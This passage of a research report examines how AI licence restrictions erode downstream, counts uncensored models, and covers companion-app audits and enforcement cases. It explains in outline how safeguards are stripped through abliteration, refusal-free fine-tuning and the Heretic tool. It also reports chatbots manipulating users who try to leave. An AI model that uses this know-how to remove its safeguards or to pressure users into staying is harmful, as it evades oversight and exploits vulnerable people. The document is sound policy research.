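Laufer and colleagues suggest that habit and market pressure towards open licences outweigh the fear of a lawsuit. But the 15% figure is a weak guide to how often people drop restrictions, because over 60% of the licence labels on the site were permissive, and a model that keeps its parent's Apache licence counts as unchanged. The rate for Gemma and Llama models alone could be much higher than 15%.

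### From a model to an application

Most people use a model through an application, so Jewitt and colleagues followed the licences from models into applications. For the 2025 audit, they took 9,112 models with more than 20 likes on Hugging Face and searched GitHub for Python code that named them. A program checked that the code loaded the model and didn't just mention it in a comment. That left 6,999 models in use across 136,375 projects. The researchers then ran a scanner over each project's licence files.

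Only 0.4% of projects that used a model under a machine-learning licence kept a licence of that kind, while 91.9% of projects that used a permissively licensed model kept a permissive licence.

In July 2026, much of the same team published another audit, *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026). It traced 232,270 chains, each running from a training dataset to a model trained on it and then to an application that used the model. This time, applications kept the model's machine-learning licence in 4.2% of cases. StarCoder, a code-writing model, has a licence that restricts its uses. Of the 321 applications with a known licence that used StarCoder, 314 dropped that licence.

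The 2026 audit also reports that permissive licences survived the whole chain from dataset to application 95.1% of the time. The comparable figure was below 7% for every category of licence that imposes real obligations.

| | 2025 audit | 2026 audit |
|---|---|---|
| Models included | More than 20 likes | Training data listed on the model's page |
| What the researchers counted | Links between a model and an application | Chains of dataset, model and application |
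| Machine-learning licences kept, model to application | 0.4% | 4.2% |
| Permissive licences kept | 91.9%, model to application | 95.1%, dataset to application |

The two audits selected models differently, so the rise from 0.4% to 4.2% doesn't mean that developers became ten times more careful. The 2026 audit could include only models whose pages list their training data, which are about 7% of those on Hugging Face. Many companies keep their training data secret, so some widely used models could be included in the 2025 audit but not in the 2026 one. The later audit also measured changes of licence only where the dataset, the model and the application all had a known licence, which excluded 62.3% of the chains.

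Counting chains also gives some applications far more weight than others. One model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, lists 21 training datasets, so one application using it can appear in up to 21 chains. A few applications that kept a restrictive licence could noticeably raise the percentage if their models listed many datasets. Neither audit separates these effects, but both found that very few applications keep a model's use restrictions.

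The high figures for permissive licences may have little to do with respect for the model's terms. In the 2025 audit, 90.6% of all licences found in GitHub projects were permissive and 0.2% were machine-learning licences. If programmers chose a licence without looking at the model's, permissive licences would still appear to carry over from model to project about 90% of the time, and machine-learning licences almost never. The measured rates were close to that, at 91.9% and 0.4%. Most programmers probably license their code as they usually do and hardly think about the model.

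### Neglect, evasion and innocent explanations

Publishing an application without the model's licence does not necessarily breach that licence. Many GitHub projects contain only code, which downloads the model from Hugging Face when someone runs it. The programmer never distributes the weights and can reasonably put an MIT licence on the code. The person who runs it may still have to accept the model developer's terms on the official download page.

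In the 2025 audit, Jewitt and colleagues took the stricter view that machine-learning licences require applications to include the original terms, even when the application's own code is under another licence. By that standard, 35.5% of 362,424 links between a model and an application broke the model's licence. In most of these violations, a permissive licence replaced a machine-learning one. The figure fell to 3.2% when they used a European Commission compatibility table that lacks the special rules for AI licences. The violation rate therefore depends heavily on a legal interpretation that no court has confirmed.

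People also neglect licences they have little reason to evade. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, found that 95.8% of models with a permissive label lacked the full licence text. When a model included both that text and a copyright notice, only 5.75% of applications preserved the notice. A programmer gains almost nothing by omitting an MIT notice, so carelessness is the likelier explanation, and it probably also explains many of the lost use restrictions.

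Automation may be one reason that licence terms are missing from some modified models' pages. Laufer and colleagues found that a fine-tuned model's description was on average about half as long as its parent's, and that about 30% of derivatives had descriptions containing a phrase such as "automatically generated". A program that writes a short standard page may omit terms that the uploader never thought about.

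Whether someone lost the restrictions through carelessness or removed them deliberately makes little difference to the next user, who doesn't see them either way, but it affects which remedy would work. Hugging Face could show the parent model's licence beside the new one and warn when they conflict, as Jewitt and colleagues recommend in the 2026 audit. A warning would help careless uploaders but wouldn't stop someone determined to remove the restrictions.

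*New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use Clauses* calls for better ways to track how people use models, because a licence would not reveal this even if it stayed attached to every copy. Existing scanners can find a restricted model in published code, but they are much worse at detecting whether an application uses it for a purpose the licence forbids. The paper suggests fingerprints that identify a model, watermarks in its output and public channels for reporting violations. It warns that without such tools people may become cynical about these licences and break them more often.

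A fingerprint could help a developer identify its model in a companion app that hides which model it runs. For example, the developer can train the model to give a particular reply to a secret prompt, then try that prompt in the app's chat window. If the fingerprint survived the app company's fine-tuning, the developer would learn whether the app runs its model. The developer would still have to show that the app manipulated people.

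### Counting uncensored models

Because licence labels don't show whether anyone has altered a model's behaviour, researchers count uncensored models. People usually advertise these models as uncensored so that others can find them.

The AI security company 10a Labs (2026), in *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, searched Hugging Face for models uploaded between January 2024 and early March 2026. It used 55 search terms, including Chinese and Japanese ones, and went through everything that 15 prolific uploaders had published. This produced 17,727 candidates. GPT-5, an OpenAI model, then sorted them into five groups:

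- 3,471 original uncensored models, whose makers had deliberately altered the model's safety behaviour
- 8,164 compressed copies of uncensored models
- 547 merges, which combine the weights of two or more models
- 178 datasets for removing safeguards or training harmful behaviour
- 5,367 false positives, which the researchers discarded

GPT-5 made a single pass, and nobody checked a sample by hand, so the error rate is unknown. The counts are of repositories, and two repositories can contain the same weights.

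Some of the makers fine-tuned a model on examples from which they had removed every refusal. Others used abliteration, which needs no fine-tuning. It relies on a 2024 finding by Andy Arditi and colleagues that a model's refusals depend largely on one direction in its internal activity. A program finds this direction by comparing how the model processes harmful and harmless requests, then edits the weights so that the model can no longer use it.

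Until late 2025, making an uncensored model took some knowledge of how language models work. Then the programmer Philipp Emanuel Weidmann released Heretic, a free tool that does it with one command. According to 10a Labs, people published about 89 original uncensored models a month before Heretic and about 338 a month afterwards. By early 2026, 54% of new ones were made with Heretic. The tool also seems to have drawn in newcomers, since the number of people or groups making uncensored models rose from roughly 640 to more than 1,055.

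Use restrictions don't seem to have kept people away from particular models. Based on 10a Labs' figures, Llama accounts for roughly 30% of the uncensored repositories and Gemma for about 10%, although Meta and Google both prohibited listed uses for most of the period. Alibaba's Qwen, much of which is under Apache 2.0, accounts for about another 30%. This is only weak evidence against deterrence, because people modify popular models most, and they might have modified even more Llama models if Meta had set no restrictions.

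Other counts differ a good deal. In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) found 11,598 uncensored models on Hugging Face by July 2025. They trained a neural network on models and datasets that people had labelled as censored or uncensored, then used it to classify others by their descriptions and their relationships to other models and datasets. For example, a model fine-tuned from an uncensored parent on a toxic dataset is probably uncensored, even if its page doesn't say so.

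Lin and colleagues used a broader definition, which covered any model without proper safeguards. The most downloaded model on their list was Mistral-7B-v0.1, with almost 20 million downloads. It is a raw model that its developer released without such safeguards, so nobody had to remove them. About three-quarters of the models on the list were compressed copies. Excluding those leaves about 2,950 models, close to the 10a Labs count of originals.

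*Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), an article on the news site Transformer, reported that Hugging Face had more than 6,500 models tagged "abliterated", "uncensored" or "heretic" in July 2026.

| Source | Period | What it counted | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10a Labs | January 2024 to March 2026 | Models with deliberately altered safety behaviour, excluding copies and merges | 3,471 |
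| 10a Labs | January 2024 to March 2026 | The same, plus compressed copies, merges and datasets | 12,360 |
| Lin and colleagues | Up to July 2025 | Models without proper safeguards, including raw models and compressed copies | 11,598 |
| Stokel-Walker | July 2026 | Models with one of three tags | More than 6,500 |

The Transformer figure is nearly twice the 10a Labs count of originals, but this doesn't mean that the number doubled between March and July. Anyone can tag a model, including someone who uploads a compressed copy, so the tagged models probably include many copies. If so, the better comparison is with the 12,360 repositories that 10a Labs found, and the Transformer figure looks low. It leaves out models whose uploaders put "uncensored" in the name or description without adding the tag, or used other words, such as "unrestricted". It also covers only models on the site at the time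 of the July count, while 10a Labs counted some that have since disappeared.

Some real growth is likely as well. In early 2026, people uploaded between 879 and 1,077 uncensored models a month, including copies. All these counts are still well under 1% of the models on Hugging Face.

"Uncensored" is also a matter of degree. When Lin and colleagues put 55 harmful requests to each of 84 uncensored models, the models complied about 69% of the time on average, compared with 23% for a group of 22 ordinary models. The label on a model's page is therefore a fair but imperfect guide to its behaviour.

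### Why re-uploads matter

An original uncensored model is often too large for a home computer. Someone else usually compresses it by storing each weight less precisely, a process called quantisation, and uploads the smaller version. According to 10a Labs, the originals had an average of 2.4 compressed copies each.

Three accounts uploaded 52% of the 8,164 compressed copies. One of them, mradermacher, uploaded 2,905 and takes requests from the public. Most people who make uncensored models don't compress them for others. 10a Labs saw no sign that the makers coordinate with the re-uploaders, who take models that are already public.

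If a developer persuades Hugging Face to delete an original model, copies can remain under other people's accounts and on other sites. Lin and colleagues searched five smaller model-sharing sites for the uncensored models in their study and found a third of them on at least one site, mostly on the Chinese sites OpenCSG and ModelScope.

10a Labs concludes that the re-uploaders are the bottleneck in the supply, so acting against a few of them would affect more models than acting against the makers. This is true now but might not last. Compression tools are free and largely automatic, and Hugging Face itself hosts one, so other people could take over the work fairly quickly. Some re-uploaders also convert models of every kind, so closing their accounts would remove many ordinary models too. RichardErkhov, one of the three largest, had published more than 26,000 models, only 364 of which were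 among the uncensored copies in the study.

Convenience seems to matter a lot to people who build applications. Ollama, a program that downloads and runs a model with a single command, appears in the instructions of 43% of the applications 10a Labs found, while 14% direct users to Hugging Face. Dolphin, a family of uncensored models, is used in 30% of the applications, which 10a Labs attributes mainly to its place in Ollama's catalogue. The number of new applications also began to rise in mid-2025, before Heretic made uncensored models more common. If small differences in convenience have this much influence, making uncensored models harder to find could discourage casual users, though a determined company would still get one.

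### What people build with them

10a Labs also searched GitHub and identified 1,643 applications that used, recommended or defaulted to an uncensored model. It classified 411 of them, or 25%, as explicitly malicious, meaning that their makers designed them for hacking, fraud, writing malware or producing content that specifically exploits the lack of safeguards. It called the other 1,232 ambiguous, because people could use them for legitimate or harmful purposes.

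The classification had no category for harmless applications. A program that summarises documents on the user's own computer would count as ambiguous if it ran on Dolphin, and document-processing tools made up 16% of the total. General chatbots made up 37% and security tools another 16%. 10a Labs defends the classification by arguing that a programmer who chooses an uncensored model has deliberately chosen to do without safeguards. Even if so, that choice alone is weak evidence of what the application is for. Here too, a language model sorted the applications without human checks.

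Lin and colleagues reached a much lower figure with human reviewers. Two security professionals spent seven days reading the instructions and code of GitHub projects and found 229 applications that used uncensored models. They judged most to be benign in purpose and classed 14, or 6%, as malicious. All 14 offered role-play or storytelling that Lin and colleagues label "not safe for work" and treat as malicious by definition. The label covers more than sexual content, since one of the 14 imitates Hitler and produces hateful speech.

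The search terms partly explain the difference. Lin and colleagues searched for the names of uncensored models, while 10a Labs also searched for terms describing applications, which may have turned up more hacking tools. The 10a Labs data are also more recent. Still, the difference is a good reason not to treat 25% as a firm estimate. Neither study measured how many people used the applications or what they did with them.

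People have lawful reasons to want a model that doesn't refuse. Security professionals attack their own systems to test them, novelists write about violence, and ordinary models sometimes refuse medical questions because they resemble dangerous ones. Lin and colleagues found 390 uncensored models advertised as having medical or anatomical knowledge. Weidmann told Stokel-Walker that removing the safeguards only "turns a model into an answering machine". That understates the risk, since some models in the same article are advertised for offensive hacking, but it reasonably describes many others.

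Role-play is the use closest to companion apps. About 30% of the uncensored models that Lin and colleagues found, 3,446 in all, were advertised for sexual or otherwise adult role-play. On GitHub, 10a Labs found 76 role-play applications of this kind, most of them small personal projects that attracted little interest. None of these studies had a category for emotional manipulation, which can occur without sexual content. A sexual companion can also break a developer's policy without manipulating anyone.

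Searches for labels such as "abliterated" might miss a model fine-tuned to be a manipulative companion. Such a model can keep all its refusals, so its maker has no reason to call it uncensored.

### Commercial services and private models

Lin and colleagues found clearer evidence of broken licences among commercial websites. They identified 52 web applications that ran on uncensored models. Of these applications, 37 offered sexual or other adult role-play, and 25 used a model whose licence prohibited commercial use. The companies behind those 25 broke the licence, unlike a programmer who publishes code under an MIT licence. However, a company that ignores a ban on commercial use might still hesitate to ignore a ban on harming people.

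These 52 applications are not a random sample. Lin and colleagues started with 188 websites that seemed to offer uncensored chat and tried to identify the models they ran by looking at settings pages, reading users' discussions and monitoring data sent between the website and the browser. They succeeded with only 65. The other 123 may have used similar models, a developer's hosted service or models of their own.

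A company that fine-tunes a model for its own use has no reason to upload the result, so its model does not appear on Hugging Face or GitHub. The counts of uncensored models are therefore closer to a minimum than to an estimate of the total. The effect of including private companies in the licence figures is harder to guess, since they may follow a model's terms more or less carefully than people who publish their code.

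## Audits of companion apps and the models they run on

Even when a company keeps its model private, anyone can download its app and chat with the model. Researchers have done this with some of the most popular companion apps and found a good deal of manipulation. It is harder to find out which models the apps run on and whether fine-tuning caused the behaviour.

### Saying goodbye to six apps

For *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and two colleagues tested how six companion apps respond when a user tries to leave: PolyBuzz, Talkie, Character.AI, Chai, Replika and Flourish. They included Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, because they expected it not to manipulate people.

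GPT-4o played the user for four exchanges with the companion. The researchers then sent a stock farewell such as "It's time for me to head out" and recorded the reply. They did this 200 times for each app, with a new account or conversation each time. Two people checked every reply for manipulation.

PolyBuzz replied manipulatively to 59% of farewells, Talkie to 57%, Replika to 31%, Character.AI to 26.5%, Chai to 13.5% and Flourish to none. The study's headline average of 37.4% excludes Flourish, and including it would lower the average to 31.2%.

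Most people leave a chatbot without saying goodbye. In three other sets of conversations, users said farewell 11.5% to 23.2% of the time. The rate passed 50% in the longest conversations, so these tactics mostly reach the people who use the apps most intensely.

The researchers tested whether the tactics work by having 1,161 US adults chat for 15 minutes with a companion that ran on GPT-4. Each participant then sent a farewell, received one of six fixed replies, and could leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a similar exchange and rated from 0 to 100 how inclined they would be to stop using such an app.

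| Reply to the farewell | Share of manipulative replies in the apps | Seconds stayed | Messages sent | Inclination to quit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | – | 16 | 0.23 | 46 |
| Hints at something the user will miss | 16% | 98 | 3.60 | 43 |
| Refuses to let the user go | 13% | 63 | 1.59 | 74 |
| Presses the user for an answer | 20% | 55 | 1.46 | 60 |
| Suggests the user is leaving too soon | 34% | 43 | 0.98 | 48 |
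| Says that leaving will hurt the chatbot | 21% | 42 | 0.93 | 70 |

The shares total more than 100% because some replies combined tactics. The experiments left out a sixth tactic, ignoring the farewell, which made up another 3%.

The most effective reply was "before you go, I want to say one more thing". It kept people chatting about six times as long as a neutral goodbye, though that meant only 82 extra seconds. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that continued after a manipulative reply. In about three-quarters of them, the user repeated that they wanted to leave, so people were not staying for enjoyment. Many answered out of politeness. In another experiment, with 1,160 people, the same reply worked about as well after five minutes of chat as after 15, so its effect doesn't seem to depend on a long relationship.

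The hint also made people no more inclined to quit than a neutral goodbye did, so a company has little commercial reason to drop it. A chatbot that begs or threatens, by contrast, may drive customers away. But these ratings came from people who had read a single exchange with a fictional app, and none of the experiments followed users for longer than one session.

### A walk through five apps

A second audit looked at the whole product, including menus, prices and notifications. Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Games with My Heart*, examined Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi as they stood in November 2025. One researcher followed a script in three rounds and recorded the screen:

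- Open the app for the first time, create an account and make a character.
- Try every free feature and send the character a few messages.
- Buy some of the app's virtual currency and a subscription, try the paid features, then cancel.

The researcher also reopened each app after 4 and 25 hours away to see what it had sent in the meantime. For the second and third rounds, two people annotated each app independently and then compared their notes.

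They looked mainly for dark patterns, which are designs that distort a user's information or choices for the company's benefit. They found 87 that concerned information, such as hidden prices or a claim that a character has "infinite" memory. Another 100 concerned choices, and over half of those made one option more prominent, for example with a large "subscribe" button beside a small X. A further 89 fitted neither category. HiWaifu played a full-screen video ad whenever the user opened a chat, and Linky included slot-machine games. Paradot announced that the character had formed memories, then asked for payment before showing them.

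Some apps used the user's relationship with the companion to encourage purchases or discourage leaving. In Replika, the companion's avatar stood in the background of the subscription screen and responded happily when the user bought things for it. When the researcher said they were going to unsubscribe and delete the app, Nomi's character answered "Wait, please don't go!", and the Linky and Replika characters asked why. This test used one message per app, so it illustrates the tactic but doesn't measure how common it is.

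The counts don't measure severity, because a tiny X button and a slot machine each count once. Apps with more screens also give annotators more to mark.

### Firms that train their own models

Neither audit identified the models behind the apps. Company statements and press reports provide some of this information, although some firms have changed their approach.

Character.AI began by training its own models. *Character.AI's Kaiju* (Ellis, 2025) describes a family of in-house models in three sizes, the smallest with 13 billion parameters. Talkie may also run on its owner's models. Sacra's *Character AI pivot to short video* lists it as a product of MiniMax, a Chinese company that develops language models, but this doesn't establish which model Talkie uses.

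A company that trains a model from scratch does not have to follow any other developer's licence or use policy. It can write its own policy and change it at any time.

### Firms that rent a closed model

A company can also pay to use a model that stays on the developer's servers. The role-play site OpenRP, for example, lets users pick Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from a menu, according to its post *Our first dev blog*. Developer restrictions are strongest in this arrangement because the developer can end access and its terms can cover prompts as well as fine-tuning.

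Replika's history suggests that a firm may switch models when such terms get in its way. Time.Graphics' *From GPT-3 to In-House Intelligence* says that Replika moved from OpenAI's GPT-3 to its own model because OpenAI's policies limited adult content and erotic role-play. This is a weak source, a timeline entry by a member of the public, and its dates don't quite fit together. If it is right, OpenAI's restriction worked on OpenAI's own service, but Replika continued without it.

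The replacement reportedly had 774 million parameters. OpenAI had by then published the weights of a version of GPT-2 that size, so the model Replika called its own may have been a fine-tuned GPT-2. A company can call a model proprietary without having trained it from scratch.

Replika's help page says the app combines the company's own models, third-party models and scripted dialogue, but does not name any of the models. Replika's maker, Luka, gave more detail to Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, which summarised the answers in its *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025). Luka said in 2023 that it refined its model using users' reactions to messages, such as "love" or "offensive", their ratings of how a conversation made them feel, and short extracts from the conversations.

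This is fine-tuning on approval, which taught the model in Williams and colleagues' experiment to manipulate simulated users. Nobody has shown that it had this effect on Replika, which says it also uses the votes to improve safety. Any outside restriction would have to come from the terms of the third-party models, so it matters which models those are.

### Firms that fine-tune open weights

Character.AI has joined this group. In August 2024 it said it saw an advantage in "making greater use of third-party LLMs alongside our own" (quoted in Willison, 2024). Its chief executive, Karandeep Anand, later told Wired that the company relied more than ever on open models such as DeepSeek and Llama, according to Futurism's *Billion Dollar AI Company Gives Up on AGI*. The company has also published its own software for fine-tuning large models (Zhang, 2025, *Character.AI Unveils pipeling-sft*).

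*Character.AI Enhances Engagement with New Open-Source Models* (Pinkston, 2025) provides rare evidence of how fine-tuning affects the use of a commercial companion app. It summarises tests in which the company tuned open models with user feedback. Time spent on the platform rose by 22% and the number of sessions by 13%. Character.AI then released one of the models, PipSqueak, to millions of people.

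A 22% rise in use isn't by itself evidence of manipulation, because users also rated 60% more messages positively and may have stayed because they liked the characters more. PipSqueak also can't explain Character.AI's manipulative farewells in the Harvard study, because the researchers collected them before late May 2025, three months before the announcement. New models don't always please users more. 404 Media's *Lobotomized Character.AI Is Showing What AI Enshittification Looks Like* describes about a thousand mostly hostile comments on PipSqueak 2, and one user elsewhere wrote "I'm no longer addicted, I guess".

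Chai probably belongs in this group too. The company behind it, Chai AI, says it trains models "optimized for entertainment" and has collected over 4 billion messages between users and bots. It also runs Chaiverse, a platform where outsiders submit models. Latent Space, a publication about AI engineering, reports that Chai deploys more than 100 models a week and can compare them on live users within three to four hours. Outsiders need weights they can alter, and few could afford to train a language model from scratch, so many of the submitted models are probably fine-tuned versions of open ones.

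Whether any restriction binds a firm in this group depends on which model it started from. Pinkston does not say which model PipSqueak is based on. If it is a version of Llama, Meta's use policy applies, and Meta can easily identify Character.AI, the sort of established company that Klyman expected clear rules to deter. If it comes from a model under MIT or Apache 2.0, the licence forbids no uses.

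### Manipulation without fine-tuning

A company can produce much of the same behaviour without changing the model's weights. In the Harvard experiments, the companion ran on GPT-4, and the researchers inserted a fixed sentence after the user's farewell. An app could do this with a short rule that detects words like "goodbye" and sends a stored reply. Replika already mixes scripted dialogue with model output, though there is no evidence that its scripts include manipulative farewells.

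A system prompt, the hidden instructions that an app sends to the model with each conversation, is more flexible. It might tell the model to say it has just remembered something it meant to mention whenever the user wants to leave. The model is unlikely to refuse, and safety training may not help much with companion behaviour in general. *CompanionSafe* (2026) tested ten language models and found that even those with strong safety remained vulnerable to problems such as manipulation and control.

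Users also write prompts. Character.AI and PolyBuzz offer millions of characters, many created by users, and the Harvard researchers picked popular ones at random. A user who writes a jealous boyfriend character will get a chatbot that objects when people leave, whatever model it runs on. Rauh and colleagues found that Linky has a category for possessive and obsessive characters. Some of the manipulative farewells may therefore be role-play that one user wrote and other users chose. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the behaviour came from training, prompts or side effects of fine-tuning.

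Flourish's clean record shows that a companion app doesn't have to pressure users to stay, but the cause is unclear. Flourish might have used a different prompt, a differently tuned model, or both. It also sold no premium extras at the time, so it had less to gain from keeping people online.

### How much a perfect ban would remove

Even if developers could stop every third party from fine-tuning a model to manipulate people, nearly all of the 276 dark patterns that Rauh and colleagues counted would remain, because buttons, advertisements and prices don't depend on a model's weights.

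The auditors also recorded 171 cases in which an app presented a character as human, for example by giving it hunger or a past. Of these, 67 were in the interface, 84 were in the model's output, and 20 could have been either. So at most 104 could come from fine-tuning, and a prompt could explain any of those 104 instead. The audit concentrated on interfaces, so these proportions don't measure how much of the harm to users comes from each source.

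The farewells are a better test because the chatbot delivers them. The ban would remove all 374 manipulative replies from the five apps only if third-party fine-tuning had caused every one, which is very unlikely. PolyBuzz and Talkie produced 232 of them, or 62%, and the study doesn't identify either app's model. If Talkie runs on a model that its owner trained, the ban wouldn't cover its 114 replies and could remove at most 260. Prompts and user-written characters probably account for many of those. A company that lost a clingy model could also quickly script similar replies, so the lasting reduction in these cruder tactics might be close to zero.

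Fine-tuning may contribute more to harms that the audits could not detect. A tester who exchanges four pleasant messages with an app would probably miss a model that manipulates only its most vulnerable users, like the one in Williams and colleagues' experiment. A perfectly enforced ban on harmful fine-tuning might prevent some of this manipulation, but nobody has measured how much of it exists in marketed apps.

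Developers can also restrict more than fine-tuning. Inkling's ban on manipulative products, for example, covers prompts and scripts too. If perfectly enforced, it would remove considerably more manipulation than a perfectly enforced ban on harmful fine-tuning, but only from products built on Inkling.

### What disclosure would settle

Outsiders often have to guess which base model and version an app uses, and therefore which terms apply and which developer could act on a breach. Lin and colleagues found that some applications rename the model or leave it out of their settings pages. *LM-Scout* (2025) describes a tool for Android apps that asks the chatbot to name three capital cities, then searches the app's network traffic for the answer to identify the software framework that supplied it. If an app sends everything through the company's own server, the traffic may reveal little more than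 that server's address.

Knowing the model's name would not show what caused the manipulation, and outside audits can't show it either, however large they are. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026) analyses 1,674 conversations between simulated users and Replika, but a harmful reply looks the same whether it came from a prompt or from the model's weights.

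A researcher would need the company's system prompt, any scripts, and access to both the original model and the tuned one to separate the effects of prompting and fine-tuning. Suppose an app tries to keep users from leaving in 40% of farewells. If the original model does so in 5% with a plain prompt and in 35% with the company's prompt, then the prompt accounts for most of the behaviour and fine-tuning adds about five points. The company's training records could also show whether it rewarded the model for keeping people online.

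A regulator can ask for some of this information. In a new investigation of Replika, the Garante (2025) required Luka to explain how it protected personal data while developing and training the model, and what kinds of data it processed. Those questions concern privacy, so Luka's answers may not include the prompt or the goal of the training.

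## Cases in which developers, hosts or prosecutors acted

A company that hosts a model can directly see information that a regulator would have to request, and it can cut off a customer within minutes. Once the weights are on other people's computers, the developer has to rely on a lawsuit, bad publicity or someone else's help.

### Controls on hosted fine-tuning

Before fine-tuning starts, a host can check the training data for examples that break its rules, then refuse the job or ask the customer to remove them. When OpenAI opened GPT-3.5 Turbo to fine-tuning in August 2023, it said that it would screen customers' training data this way, using its moderation tools and a system built on GPT-4.

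A host can also test the finished model before the customer can use it. In 2025, OpenAI's fine-tuning guide described tests in 13 categories, including hate, self-harm, sexual content and propaganda. If too many of the tuned model's answers failed in any category, OpenAI blocked the model. These tests can catch effects that no single training example reveals, such as the accidental loss of refusals that Qi and colleagues found. However, none of the categories covered emotional dependence or pressure to keep chatting.

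If the host later suspends the account, the customer loses the tuned model as well as access to the original. The customer can keep its training examples but has to find another model and train again.

These checks detect openly harmful content much better than harm that depends on context, so a host will miss some harmful jobs and reject some legitimate ones.

### Project December

The best-known suspension of a companion product predates most of these checks. In 2020, the game designer Jason Rohrer launched Project December, a website where people talked to chatbots running on OpenAI's GPT-3. Rohrer's own chatbot, Samantha, was a friendly companion named after the AI in the film *Her*. Users could also make their own by writing a short description of a character and a sample of its speech.

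In July 2021, the San Francisco Chronicle reported that Joshua Barbeau had used the site to imitate his dead fiancée. The article brought in many new users, and Rohrer asked OpenAI for permission to serve more of them. In September, The Register reported that OpenAI had set three conditions: Rohrer had to stop users from making their own chatbots, filter the conversations and install a tool to monitor them for misuse. Rohrer refused, objecting that the conversations were private, and OpenAI ended the site's access to GPT-3.

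Because OpenAI controlled every use of the model, it could fully enforce its restriction on its own service without going to court or proving that it had lost money. It could do this even though Rohrer's users had only written prompts and had not fine-tuned anything.

Rohrer kept the site running on weaker models, including some with public weights, and later charged $10 to "simulate the dead". OpenAI had therefore made the product worse without ending it. Replika reportedly also continued with a smaller model after leaving GPT-3. The loss of quality was considerable in 2021, when GPT-J, one of the best open-weight language models, had 6 billion parameters, compared with GPT-3's 175 billion. A company that lost access today would have much better alternatives.

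It is also unclear how much harm the suspension prevented. OpenAI objected to the lack of controls and did not have to show that Samantha or the other chatbots had hurt anyone. Barbeau had found the conversations comforting.

### GPT-4chan

One of the first public disputes over a harmful fine-tuned model also involved GPT-J. In 2022, Yannic Kilcher, who makes videos about machine learning, fine-tuned it on more than three years of posts from a 4chan message board notorious for racism. Kilcher used the result, GPT-4chan, to run bots that posted about 15,000 messages on the board in a day without telling other users that a machine had written them. Kilcher also uploaded the weights to Hugging Face.

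EleutherAI, the research group that developed GPT-J, had released it under Apache 2.0 and so had no use restriction to enforce. Any action had to come from Hugging Face. The company first disabled the feature that let visitors try the fine-tuned model in a browser, but left the download available. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, wrote that the company did not support the experiment. As criticism grew, Hugging Face blocked the download as well.

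By then, people had downloaded the model more than 1,000 times. Copies kept circulating elsewhere, and the makers of a popular program for running models at home told users where to find them. Hundreds of AI researchers signed a letter condemning Kilcher's use of the bots, but he faced no legal penalty.

Hugging Face's decision probably kept some curious people from trying the model. Blocking the browser version may have done more than blocking the download, since anyone could have used the browser version without technical knowledge or a suitable computer. The decision could not stop people who already had the weights, and anyone with a similar collection of posts could have repeated the fine-tuning.

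### Llama and Chinese military researchers

In November 2024, Reuters reported on ChatBIT, a model that Chinese researchers, some of them from an institute of the People's Liberation Army, had described in a paper that June. They had fine-tuned an early 13-billion-parameter Llama model to answer questions about military matters. Unlike EleutherAI, Meta had a rule it could invoke, because its use policy prohibited military applications.

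Meta told Reuters that any use of its models by the Chinese military was "unauthorized and contrary to our acceptable use policy". It also played down the importance of a single, outdated model compared with China's own spending on AI. Meta does not seem to have taken further action.

Meta seems to have had few other options. The researchers had the weights, so Meta could not cut off their access by closing an account. They had published their names, so Meta knew who they were, but a US judgment would have had little effect on an army institute in China. They also don't seem to have worried much about the licence, since they named Llama in their paper.

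A few days after the report, Meta announced that it would let US government agencies and their contractors use Llama for national security work. The ban on military uses therefore became partly a rule about which military could use the model. Meta can make such exceptions to its own policy, but it may then find the policy harder to present as a firm moral limit.

### Cursor and Kimi K2.5

Publicity had more effect in a dispute over credit for a model. On 19 March 2026, Cursor, a company that sells AI tools for programmers, launched a model called Composer 2. *Beyond the source code* (Yuskeselieva, 2026) describes how an outside developer discovered within hours that Cursor had built it on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI. The name appeared in the data that Cursor's service sent back to users.

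Kimi K2.5's modified MIT licence required large commercial users to credit the model. Cursor, which had more than a million daily users and a valuation of nearly $50 billion, did not mention Kimi at the launch. Its co-founder admitted that this was a mistake. Moonshot then described the arrangement as "an authorized commercial partnership" and did not publicly press a claim. Yuskeselieva leaves open whether Cursor broke the licence.

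The case is still a useful example of pressure without a lawsuit. Cursor depends on customers who care where their software comes from, and it may need Moonshot as a supplier again. Admitting the omission was somewhat embarrassing, but a long argument could have been worse for the company. Cursor also did not have to give up the model or change what Composer 2 did. A companion company that had to stop manipulating its users might lose revenue, so it would have a stronger reason to resist.

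Cursor accessed Kimi through Fireworks AI, which runs open-weight models for other companies. Yuskeselieva points out that customers of such a service never download the model and may never see the licence file. But the host knows which model it is running, and could show customers the licence or require them to accept it. It could also close an account at the developer's request, though there is no sign that Moonshot asked for this in Cursor's case.

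The outside developer found the connection only because Cursor left Kimi's name in its data. A more careful company would have removed the name. Yuskeselieva cites a test by Ivica Nikolić, Teodora Baluta and Prateek Saxena that checks whether one model derives from another using only the models' answers. When the test identified a derivative, it was right 90% to 95% of the time on benchmarks covering more than 600 models.

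A developer that searched thousands of companion apps might get more false alarms. Suppose it tests 1,000 apps, of which 20 use its model. A test that correctly flags 18 of the 20 but wrongly flags 2% of the other 980 would produce about 20 false alarms. Fewer than half of the flagged apps would use the model, which would justify further investigation but not a public accusation.

### Z.ai's delayed release of GLM-5.3

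In these cases, the developer or host responded after someone had used the model. Z.ai, a Chinese company also called Zhipu AI, tried to reduce misuse before releasing the weights of GLM-5.3.

Z.ai announced the model on 14 August 2026 and warned that it was very good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the controls. Meanwhile, only selected security partners could use the model, in controlled environments. KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026) adds that Z.ai said these abilities had developed faster than it expected.

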